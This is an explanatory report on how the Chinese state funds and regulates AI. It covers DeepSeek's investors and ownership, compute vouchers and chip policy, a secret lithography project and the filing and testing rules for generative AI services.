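Public money often reaches technology companies through government guidance funds. Ministries, provinces and cities set up these funds to invest in industries they favor and to attract private investors. In return for investing, a city will typically want the company to open an office or factory there.

The central government invests in AI through the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in The Wire China that this money came from the third phase of the state's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund. The Big Fund is meant to reduce China's dependence on foreign chip suppliers. The AI fund has a similar goal of self-sufficiency and invests in everything from chip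 design to AI applications.

Technology companies in China would find it hard to avoid state money altogether. China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape*, a summary of a South China Morning Post article, reports that state-linked investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital in the country's private equity market in 2022, up from 79 percent a year earlier. Private equity here means investment in unlisted companies. The figure does not measure how much of those companies the state owns, and private fund managers may decide where the money goes. The year is a little doubtful, since the article appeared in July 2026 and would more naturally have used a recent figure.

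A state investor can also buy a very small stake with special rights, often called a golden share. In 2021 one took 1 percent of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. Such a stake gives the state information and a voice in decisions, and the company can hope for easier relations with regulators.

Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and a symposium that Xi Jinping held for private business leaders that February. Such invitations bring a company prestige, and local officials and banks take them as a sign of political favor. The meetings also let leaders tell founders in person what they expect.

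Government buyers offer revenue and can set conditions on security or on the use of Chinese chips. This matters less to DeepSeek than to a company that sells licenses, because the local governments and state companies that rushed to adopt its models in 2025 could download the weights for free.

Communist Party rules require a party branch in any company with at least three party members. In a state company the party committee takes part in major decisions, while in a private one the branch mainly organizes its members and passes on policy. A private company's branch gives managers a channel to officials and the party a presence inside the company. No public evidence shows that a party branch has influenced DeepSeek's research.

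### From a hedge fund to outside investors

Liang made his money at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he founded that trades using mathematical models. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer in 2023, and with the fund's backing it needed no outside investors for almost three years. So no state fund had a stake in the company when officials began courting Liang in early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1.

DeepSeek started looking for outside money in April 2026 to develop its models and buy more computing power. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang led the funding round himself with about 20 billion yuan of his own money. Some observers had expected the Big Fund to lead it. The internet company Tencent put in about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The retailer JD.com, the games company NetEase and several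 venture capital firms also took part. The round raised about 51 billion yuan in total, which English-language reports usually round to $7 billion.

The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund contributed about 980 million yuan, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). That was about 2 percent of the round and less than a sixtieth of the fund's starting capital. In return, the fund received 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, according to company registration records cited in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). That price values DeepSeek at 350 billion yuan, while Jiang's source put the value at about 400 billion.

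The other outside investors invested in DeepSeek through a limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, which held 8.52 percent of the company after the first round. New shares issued in the second round have since reduced that to about 7 percent. As limited partners, the investors receive a share of the gains, but the general partner, a company of which Liang owns 99 percent, makes the decisions. The investors gave up their voting rights and promised not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek goes public sooner.

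The AI fund was the one exception, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American technology publication The Information. It did not have to join Liang's partnership, give up its votes or accept the five-year limit on selling. This is the only special treatment of the fund that has become public, and there are no reports of it having a board seat, a veto or a golden share like the one in ByteDance's subsidiary. A direct shareholder can normally vote, but the fund cannot outvote Liang with its 0.28 percent stake.

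The 2 percent leaves out some state money that came in through other investors. Several large state banks hold small stakes through a national fund for green development, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026).

### The July pause and the second round

DeepSeek began raising money again almost at once, but in late July it told prospective investors that it was putting the deal on hold. Posts had spread widely online about what Liang had supposedly told investors during the first round about Nvidia's chips and how far Chinese AI was behind or ahead of American AI. Liang was reportedly unhappy about the posts, which Bloomberg could not authenticate (China Money Network, 2026). The reporting attributes the pause to Liang, though official pressure is conceivable because the subject was politically sensitive.

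Reports of the second round's size range from 10 billion to 105.5 billion yuan, mainly because they describe different stages of the negotiations. Before the pause, DeepSeek wanted at least 10 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) gives an initial target of 50 billion, which rose to about 100 billion and finally to 105.5 billion. The widely repeated figure of $12 billion, or at least 80 billion yuan, comes from early October, when TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) described the deal as close to done. By the end of the month, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* had details of a larger deal.

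One reason for the increase was the price of chips. While DeepSeek was raising the money, the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose in China from about 15 million to 19 million yuan. DeepSeek also wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended.

DeepSeek has not confirmed the total, and the company registry does not record what investors paid, but the registered shares allow a check. The new investors joined a second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653 percent of the partnership's capital, which implies that the partners together paid about 104.5 billion. The AI fund, which is not one of the partners, reportedly paid another 1 billion. That brings the sum to about 105.5 billion yuan, which matches the total reported in October.

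The same method gives approximate amounts for the state-linked investors, using the percentages that 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, lists for all 31 new partners.

| State-linked investor | Share of the partnership | Approximate payment (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 billion |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 billion |
| Vehicle linked to the insurer China Life | 4.78% | 5.0 billion |
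| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 billion |
| Two vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC | 1.91% | 2.0 billion |
| Fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60% | 1.7 billion |
| National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | Outside the partnership | 1.0 billion |

These payments add up to 28.7 billion yuan, or 27 percent of the round, which matches The Information's figure for state investors. Over both rounds, state investors' share was about 19 percent, compared with 42 percent for technology companies. Some of the other partners may also manage public money, so the state's share may be higher.

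State-linked investors supplied more than a quarter of the new money but own only about 5 percent of DeepSeek. They hold about 4.6 percent through the second partnership and a little under 0.4 percent through the AI fund. The fund's current stake is an estimate. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan, and 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the partnership took 3,438,974 yuan of that. The remaining 32,237 yuan of registered capital is about what a direct investor would have received for 1 billion yuan. If it went to the AI fund, the fund's stake rose from 0.28 to 0.39 percent.

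Liang holds about 67.42 percent, directly and indirectly. As in the first round, a company he controls is the general partner, and the investors have no votes. China Mobile therefore paid about 8 billion yuan, eight times what the AI fund paid in the same round, but did not get even the small vote that the fund has.

### Is DeepSeek typical?

Liang could negotiate on these terms partly because he was so rich. In October 2026 the Hurun list of China's richest people put his fortune at 280 billion yuan, the seventh largest in the country. Much of that must be his stake in DeepSeek, but unlike most founders of AI companies, he also had billions in cash to invest.

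Other Chinese start-ups have relied more on big technology companies. Alibaba, which develops its own Qwen models, has reportedly invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). Angela Huyue Zhang notes that Alibaba made some of these investments partly in credits for its cloud service. A start-up that accepts the credits has to do its computing on Alibaba's machines. A private investor may limit such a company's day-to-day choices more than a state fund would.

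Z.ai has closer ties to the state than DeepSeek does. It grew out of Tsinghua, a state university in Beijing, and in March 2025 it took money from city-owned investment companies in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. It has since listed in Hong Kong, where it was worth $95 billion in June 2026. Moonshot, still private, was valued at $30 billion at the time. Alibaba has been listed for much longer and can pay for AI research out of its other businesses, so it has little need for a guidance fund.

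DeepSeek is therefore unusual in how much its founder still owns and how long it went without outside money. It became more typical in 2026, and its investors now include a large internet company, state telecom operators, a state AI fund and many of the usual venture capital firms. But the known state share of its funding, about 19 percent, is still far below the 90 percent reported for private equity as a whole. The comparison is rough because the market figure probably includes state money inside private funds, which the DeepSeek figure mostly leaves out.

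### Does state money amount to control?

One reading is that the state is investing to gain control of DeepSeek. State investors provided 2 percent of the money in the first round and 27 percent in the second, a few months later. They include China's largest mobile operator, which sells cloud services and could become an important distributor of DeepSeek's models. CITIC Securities, the bank preparing DeepSeek's stock market listing, is also an investor. The AI fund has a small stake but got terms that Tencent did not.

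Angela Huyue Zhang makes a more specific version of this argument. She compares the Chinese government to the operator of a digital platform, which attracts companies with subsidies, regulates how they deal with each other and makes it hard for them to leave. She thinks the investment in DeepSeek helps the state align the company's models with Chinese chips, and considers it "naive" to see the investment simply as support for a national champion. If developers around the world use models that run best on Chinese chips, demand for the chips will grow. Her evidence is that DeepSeek worked closely with Huawei to adapt its V4 models to Huawei's Ascend chips.

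The timing weakens this evidence. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, and the AI fund became a shareholder in July. The stake may reward or reinforce DeepSeek's work with Huawei, but it cannot have started that work. DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to support other chips, because Nvidia's are expensive in China. Zhang's theory would gain support if DeepSeek gave up performance or customers to favor Chinese hardware after the state invested, but no such case has been reported so far.

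The second round gives a good deal of support to the other reading, that founders still decide. DeepSeek vetted the investors and turned down at least one that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. Some investors asked for better terms through their fund managers but were mostly told there was no room for negotiation, and they received little information about the company. 杨 reports that one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining Liang's partnership. If the state had been dictating the terms, DeepSeek would presumably have changed the structure to suit that investor, as it had for the AI fund.

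Liang's stated goals also differ from the government's. He is aiming for AGI, and in May 2026 he told investors that DeepSeek wanted to work only on things that made its models more intelligent. The government's AI Plus plan is mostly about using AI, and an investor who controlled DeepSeek on the state's behalf would probably push it toward practical applications. Such a push may still happen, since many of the industrial investors joined to find uses for the models in their own businesses.

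The ownership records fit the second reading much better. Liang holds about two-thirds of the shares and controls nearly all of the outside investors' votes, and he used that position to set terms for state companies. The case for state control is stronger when it rests on government powers instead of shares. Officials can regulate DeepSeek's products, and its staff reportedly face limits on foreign travel. Officials would have these powers even if the state had never invested.

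The planned stock market listing will give Chinese authorities another way to put pressure on Liang. DeepSeek intends to apply to Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies, by the end of 2026 and to list in 2027, according to market reports cited in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026). The authorities could block the listing, as they did Ant Group's, and even a delay would put pressure on Liang because his investors will want to sell. The listing could also reveal whether any shareholders have special rights, because a prospectus would normally have to disclose important agreements between the company and its shareholders.

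### The contrast with the weapons institutes

The institutes that designed China's atomic and hydrogen bombs had no shareholders. The Second Ministry of Machine Building paid for the Ninth Institute, appointed its managers and decided what it should work on. The ministry needed nobody else's consent when it made Yu Min's two-stage design the main line of work in December 1965. China still runs its nuclear weapons research this way at the Ninth Institute's successor, the China Academy of Engineering Physics.

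The state has no such position at DeepSeek. It could try to force a change of direction through regulators, the courts or pressure on Liang, and he might well give in. But it would be acting from outside, against an owner with his own money and plans, and would risk driving away the researchers who make the company valuable. The managers of the Ninth Institute could not have refused a ministry's money over its terms, whereas DeepSeek has offered state investors its own terms, which most of those that wanted to invest accepted.

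## State support for computing power and chips

Compute is the scarce input for frontier AI, as highly enriched uranium was for the bomb. The Lanzhou enrichment plant belonged to the state and supplied a single program, but Chinese AI developers buy or rent compute from many suppliers, including private cloud companies, state telecom operators and data centers abroad. The state mostly tries to make compute cheaper and more plentiful, and increasingly wants the chips to be Chinese. Chipmaking is the only part of this effort that it runs anything like the secret nuclear program of the 1960s.

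### The national network of data centers

In 2022 the central government launched a project called Eastern Data, Western Computing. Most users of computing live in the crowded east, while land and electricity are cheaper in the west. According to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, the project shifts more of the work that can wait, such as offline analysis and backups, to data centers in central and western regions. Eastern data centers keep the work that needs a fast response. Training an AI model can also happen far from its users, so much of it could in principle move west.

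China's national computing network has eight hubs, ten clusters of data centers and three zones that coordinate computing with the power supply. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) puts the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. One exaflops is a quintillion calculations per second. Nvidia's H100, an American AI chip, performs about a thousandth as many at a numerical precision common in training. If officials count at the same precision, China's total, which includes private companies' capacity, equals about 2.2 million H100s.

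Customers can shop for computing capacity on a national online platform with more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers. The industry ministry can now monitor computing power across the country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Such monitoring would help the government ration compute if it wanted to, but the platform works as a marketplace.

Companies pay for most of the construction. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan in new direct* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the planning agency said it expected 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, mainly from enterprises, which can include state-owned ones. The agency includes computing in a building program that also covers water, power grids, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. The program is also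 meant to raise domestic demand, so part of the motive is economic stimulus.

The draft plan for a $295 billion national computing grid, which made headlines in June 2026, is less of a departure than it seemed. According to Bloomberg's report, as summarized in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), the planning agency would connect the country's scattered data centers by 2028, and the state telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology. The plan was still in early discussions, according to The Standard's *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*.

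Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already given the same figure, 2 trillion yuan over five years, in January 2025. They presented it as the total investment that the construction would bring about, not as a government budget. Trivium calls the sum "peanuts". It comes to about $59 billion a year, while The Standard expects large American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026 alone.

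Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, which works best when they are of the same type and close together. Connecting scattered data centers therefore does not make them equivalent to one large one. In its *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, lists incompatible hardware in different regions, network bottlenecks and a poor match between supply and demand as growing problems for the industry. Local governments made the mismatch worse by rushing to build data centers. As a result, data centers in one province can be idle while developers elsewhere compete for good chips.

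### Compute vouchers

Many local governments issue vouchers that cover part of what companies and universities pay to rent computing power. At least 17 cities had promised them, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000, according to an early Financial Times count summarized in China Economic Review's *China offers AI 'vouchers' to start-ups*. The cities wanted to help start-ups because big technology companies were taking so much of the supply. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) announces 600 million yuan of vouchers that cover up to 30 percent of the rent, plus smaller sums for buying training data and using other companies' models. Some local governments pay up to 80 percent for small businesses, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*.

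Shenzhen, where Huawei and Tencent have their headquarters, has one of the larger subsidy programs for AI computing power, at 500 million yuan a year, according to News Minimalist's *Chinese cities launch subsidies to enhance access to AI computing power*. Under Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025), companies, universities and research institutes in the city qualify for vouchers if they spend at least 500,000 yuan a year renting compute to train or run large AI models. The vouchers cover up to 50 percent of the contract, or up to 60 percent for a company less than a year old, with a limit of 10 million yuan a year per applicant.

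For example, a start-up might rent one server with eight H100 chips for a year. SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026), a market report from August, lists such a server in the eastern province of Zhejiang at 76,000 yuan a month. At that price, and with the largest discount the rules allow, the start-up would pay the following in Shenzhen.

| | One server for a year (yuan) | 100 servers for a year (yuan) |
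|---|---|---|
| No voucher | 912,000 | 91.2 million |
| Voucher for 50 percent | 456,000 | 81.2 million |
| Voucher for 60 percent, company under a year old | 364,800 | 81.2 million |

The voucher covers half the rent on one server but only 11 percent of the rent on a hundred, because the renter reaches the 10 million yuan limit at about 22 servers. A hundred servers hold 800 chips, far fewer than a frontier developer needs. At these prices, Shenzhen's entire annual voucher budget would pay half the rent on about 1,100 servers. The vouchers can keep a small company or a university group running, but they make little difference to a company like DeepSeek.

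Rising prices also reduce the value of these subsidies. H100 rental prices in China rose by roughly 20 to 30 percent between October 2025 and April 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026). Shanghai's 30 percent discount does little more than cancel that increase. When chips are this scarce, subsidizing renters may even push prices up, so that some of the money goes to server owners.

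Shenzhen's conditions mostly guard against fraud. Applicants submit audited accounts and tax records, agree to an audit of the compute they use, and later show what they used it for. Other public subsidies for the same project may not exceed half of the contract. The city pays the data center after it has done the work, and the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau bars it from having ownership ties to the customer. The data center also needs a telecom license, a system that logs usage, and at least 300 petaflops of capacity (about 300 H100s). Jiangxi, an inland province, introduced its own voucher rules in August 2026, and the Jiangxi Development and Reform Commission (2026) can reclaim money from applicants who lie.

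Shenzhen does not ask for shares or intellectual property in return for its vouchers, and its guide for applicants does not require Chinese chips or a particular use for the model. The vouchers therefore do not fit well with the Jamestown Foundation's argument that AI companies must "align with Party-defined missions" to get state support under the new whole-nation system.

### Cheaper electricity for Chinese chips

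Some local electricity subsidies depend on which chips a data center uses. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, three inland regions with many data centers, were cutting the power bills of large data centers by up to half if they used Chinese chips. Data centers with Nvidia chips do not qualify, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips*. The local governments acted after technology companies complained to regulators about the cost of running chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer.

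Those chips use 30 to 50 percent more power than Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, according to TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption*. With a 50 percent discount, a job that uses 100 yuan of full-price electricity on H20s would still cost only 65 to 75 yuan on Chinese chips. Trivium China (2025) sees the policy as a way to use one of China's few advantages over the United States in AI infrastructure, its cheap and plentiful power.

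But electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*, the discount lowers the price to about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which implies a full price of around 0.8 yuan. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so even at the full price its electricity costs roughly 70,000 yuan a year, less than a tenth of the rent in the example above. The same article mentions cash incentives large enough to run a data center for about a year, which may matter more. Neither subsidy makes Chinese chips faster or their software work as well as Nvidia's.

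### Limits on foreign chips

Chinese authorities have also told new data center projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. A private company in the northwest had to suspend a project because it had taken state funds and planned to use Nvidia chips.

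The rule could reach far into the private sector, because most Chinese data centers have received some state funding. Reuters' sources did not know whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. The 80 percent requirement in the June 2026 draft plan would allow some foreign technology, so the government may have relaxed the stricter rule or may never have applied it everywhere.

Keeping foreign chips out guarantees customers for Chinese designers but makes compute scarcer in the short run. Researchers at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describe the domestic chips as "neither as good nor as plentiful as Western ones". The government is accepting slower progress in order to depend less on American suppliers later. If it only wanted the best AI models as soon as possible, it would presumably let data centers use any chip they could get.

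Private companies continued to use Nvidia chips. Nvidia told Reuters that its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent in 2022 to zero. But smuggled chips were still widely available, and Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

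### The chip fund

The central government invests in the chip industry mainly through the Big Fund, which began in 2014. The fund's third phase, registered in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) from the finance ministry, large state banks and other state investors. Unlike a city that hands out vouchers, the fund becomes a part-owner of the companies it supports by buying shares in makers of chips, chipmaking equipment and materials.

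About a sixth of the third phase went into the AI fund, and the rest has to cover a whole industry for years. For comparison, Alibaba alone invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, largely in cloud computing and data centers, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

Access to equipment is a tighter constraint than money. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker and one of the fund's investments, cannot easily expand its production of advanced chips because American sanctions restrict the equipment it can buy, and no foreign company may sell China the machine it most lacks.

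### The secret lithography project

Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon, a process called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows finer circuits. A laser hits molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns it into a plasma that gives off the light. Extremely precise mirrors focus it. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, at around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

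Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype chipmaking machine in early 2025. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced extreme ultraviolet light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters' sources made the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb.

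The project is organized in a way that resembles China's own bomb program. State media have identified Ding Xuexiang, the director of the Central Science and Technology Commission, as the person in charge of the country's chip strategy, which includes the project. Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes across the country in an effort involving thousands of engineers, and its chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs the national leadership. The Central Special Committee provided this kind of coordination between organizations in the 1960s, though a company now handles part of it.

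The secrecy is just as strict. One engineer who had worked at ASML received an identity card with a false name when he joined, and he met former colleagues there who were also using aliases. Huawei keeps its chip teams apart so that they do not know what the others are doing. Many team members sleep at work during the week, and those on sensitive tasks have limited phone access.

Both programs also relied on foreign knowledge. Soviet specialists taught Chinese engineers openly under intergovernmental agreements. The Shenzhen team learned from former ASML employees, many of them recently retired and born in China. It also learned from secondhand parts of older machines, sometimes bought through intermediaries that hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components while a camera films each desk. Reuters' sources considered the ASML veterans essential, much as Shen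 and Xia consider Soviet help essential to the 1964 test.

But the state has to attract these experts, because it cannot order them to come as Zhou Enlai ordered physicists to move. In official documents, the government offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan and help with buying a home. The Changchun Institute of Optics, which got the ultraviolet light to work with the prototype's optical system, advertised "uncapped" salaries for researchers with doctorates.

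The technical goals also differ, because a nuclear test has to work once, while a chip factory needs a machine that prints the same fine patterns every day with few defects. Qian Xuesen made a similar argument in 1956 when he favored missiles, which fly once, over aircraft. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but its technology did not produce commercial chips until almost two decades later. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, pointed out to Reuters that the Chinese team can at least study a working design. The team's biggest problem is the optics, because it cannot get mirrors as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

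Most of what is known about the laboratory comes from two people. Other sources confirmed Huawei's role and the false identity cards, and patent filings, job advertisements and policy documents support other details. The account is plausible, but nobody outside the project has tested how well the machine works. The machine had not relieved the chip shortage by December 2026. Chinese designers still depended on SMIC's limited output and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had suspended some of their orders for advanced chips.

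The government has put its most secretive and centralized AI work into the equipment it cannot buy, while it lets companies compete to build the models. This equipment work is the part of China's AI effort that most closely matches the nuclear program, and it fits the five-year plan's promise of "unconventional measures" for chips.

### How much compute the state supplies

No published figure gives the state's share of the compute that leading AI developers use, but the available spending figures suggest its direct contribution is small. Reuters reviewed government tenders and found more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data center projects between 2021 and November 2025, or a little over $20 billion a year. That money was for projects across the country, many of them unrelated to frontier AI. Alibaba invested almost as much as that annual average, about $18.5 billion, in the year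 to March 2026, and Tencent invested 53 billion yuan (nearly $8 billion) in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

The vouchers add little. If 17 cities each offered as much as Shanghai, the total would be about 10 billion yuan, a third of what Tencent alone had planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2027.

State-owned companies supply more computing power than the government does directly. China Mobile is building large AI data centers, and SMM expected the shortage of high-end compute to ease once telecom operators began renting out a cluster of Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips in late 2026. An AI developer that rents from these companies uses state property, but it is a paying customer and can also rent from Alibaba. If private alternatives disappeared, the state could use this supply to control developers.

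Chinese developers have depended heavily on data centers abroad for their most demanding work, mostly in Southeast Asia, where they could rent Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow into China. That option is shrinking. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). In November, new American rules restricted Chinese companies' remote access to the chips.

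The restrictions soon put Z.ai behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Experts interviewed for AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) also expected the restrictions to strengthen the government's determination to develop advanced chips at home.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese chips, including chips of their own design, but AsiaOne's sources doubt that Chinese factories can make enough. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget, and one source expects its overall spending to fall next year. If the state had a large reserve of suitable compute, it could have lent it to these companies instead.

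## The rules for generative AI services

Chinese companies need approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to offer an AI model to the Chinese public, but not to train one. The regulator and six other government bodies issued the main rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI, in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. A national standard describes the tests a service must pass, and separate rules require labels on AI-made content. A general AI law has been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023, but China still had none in October 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

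The rules are easiest to follow through an example, such as a start-up in Shenzhen that is developing a chatbot.

### What the rules cover

The Interim Measures do not apply to a chatbot that only a start-up's own staff use. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other institutions that "research, develop, and use" generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, according to the English translation archived by AGORA as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The exemption does not depend on how capable the model is. Other laws, such as those on personal data, still apply.

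The rules cover a start-up's chatbot once it opens to the public, whether people use it through an app or an API. They also cover services offered from abroad, and the regulator can have those services blocked if they break Chinese rules. The text does not mention open model releases.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The regulations do not define these terms. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice the requirement applies to every AI service open to the public, including image generators. A start-up therefore has to file even if its public chatbot only gives cooking advice.

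### The April draft and the final text

In April 2023 the regulator had published a stricter draft for comment. The table compares the final text with DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023).

| | April 2023 draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Apparently covered | Exempt if the public cannot use the result |
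| Answers | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take measures to make them more accurate |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | Every product, before it opens to the public | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people |
| Banned answers | Filter them and prevent a repeat within three months | Stop, remove and correct them, with no fixed deadline |
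| Users | Must give their real identity | Sign a service agreement if they register |
| Fines where other laws are silent | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The change in the first row is less certain than the others. DigiChina's translation applies the draft to research and development as well as to public services, but the Chinese sentence can also be read as covering only those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public. The final text adopted the narrower scope. Real-name registration may have changed less than the table suggests, because the draft based that requirement on the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force.

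No developer could have met the draft's demand for accuracy, since language models regularly produce false statements. The Carnegie Endowment describes the pushback against the draft as unprecedented. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific proposals for changes, while large companies lobbied quietly. Baidu had a particular interest because it had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft. The final text adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese AI scholar, titled an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

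The final text is stricter in one respect, because it requires providers to report illegal content and illegal use to the authorities, which the draft did not. The draft explicitly required providers to cut off users who write malicious software. The final text replaced that requirement with a general clause on illegal activities.

### Tests before launch

The start-up has to check its training data and its chatbot's answers against a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies that want to file a large model treat it as binding. It builds on a February 2024 technical document that lists more than 30 safety risks, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement,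 according to CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*.

Assessors review 4,000 items of training data by hand and scan a 10 percent sample with software. More than 98 percent of the scanned sample must be acceptable. Assessors then ask the chatbot 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The start-up also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse to answer. Assessors ask 300 of these, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of them.

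A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers to the general questions and still pass, but it may answer no more than 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. These allowances reflect the fact that developers cannot fully control a language model. A chatbot that passes may still fail when users try to trick it, because they will ask questions that are not in the test.

### The filing

The start-up then makes two separate filings. The one for its algorithm is standardized and done online. The start-up submits its business license, names an employee responsible for the algorithm, and completes a security self-assessment on a template for its type of service. It also describes how users reach each function, how many people use the product each month and how it protects minors.

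The filing for a large model also involves the regulator's local office. The start-up submits its service agreement, its instructions to data labelers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials and the start-up then go through several rounds of consultation and testing. Pi and colleagues note that no law explicitly provides for this process. The April draft required the assessment "before" a service opened to the public, but Article 17 of the final text omits that word. The practice is stricter than the text, because regulators treat the filing as approval to launch.

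Pi and colleagues are also unsure whether officials can fully verify such detailed submissions. Outsiders cannot check them because the regulator publishes only basic facts about each algorithm, such as its owner and purpose, in Word documents that users have to download one by one.

A company that builds its chatbot on a model someone else has already filed only has to register with the local office, which keeps a record but does not conduct a full review.

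By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 applications had completed the simpler registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Carnegie gives the number of filings for 2023 and 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 figure.

| Period | Services filed | Total at the end |
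|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 |

These figures do not include applications that the regulator rejected or that companies gave up on. They show that approval has become routine, but not how hard it is to get.

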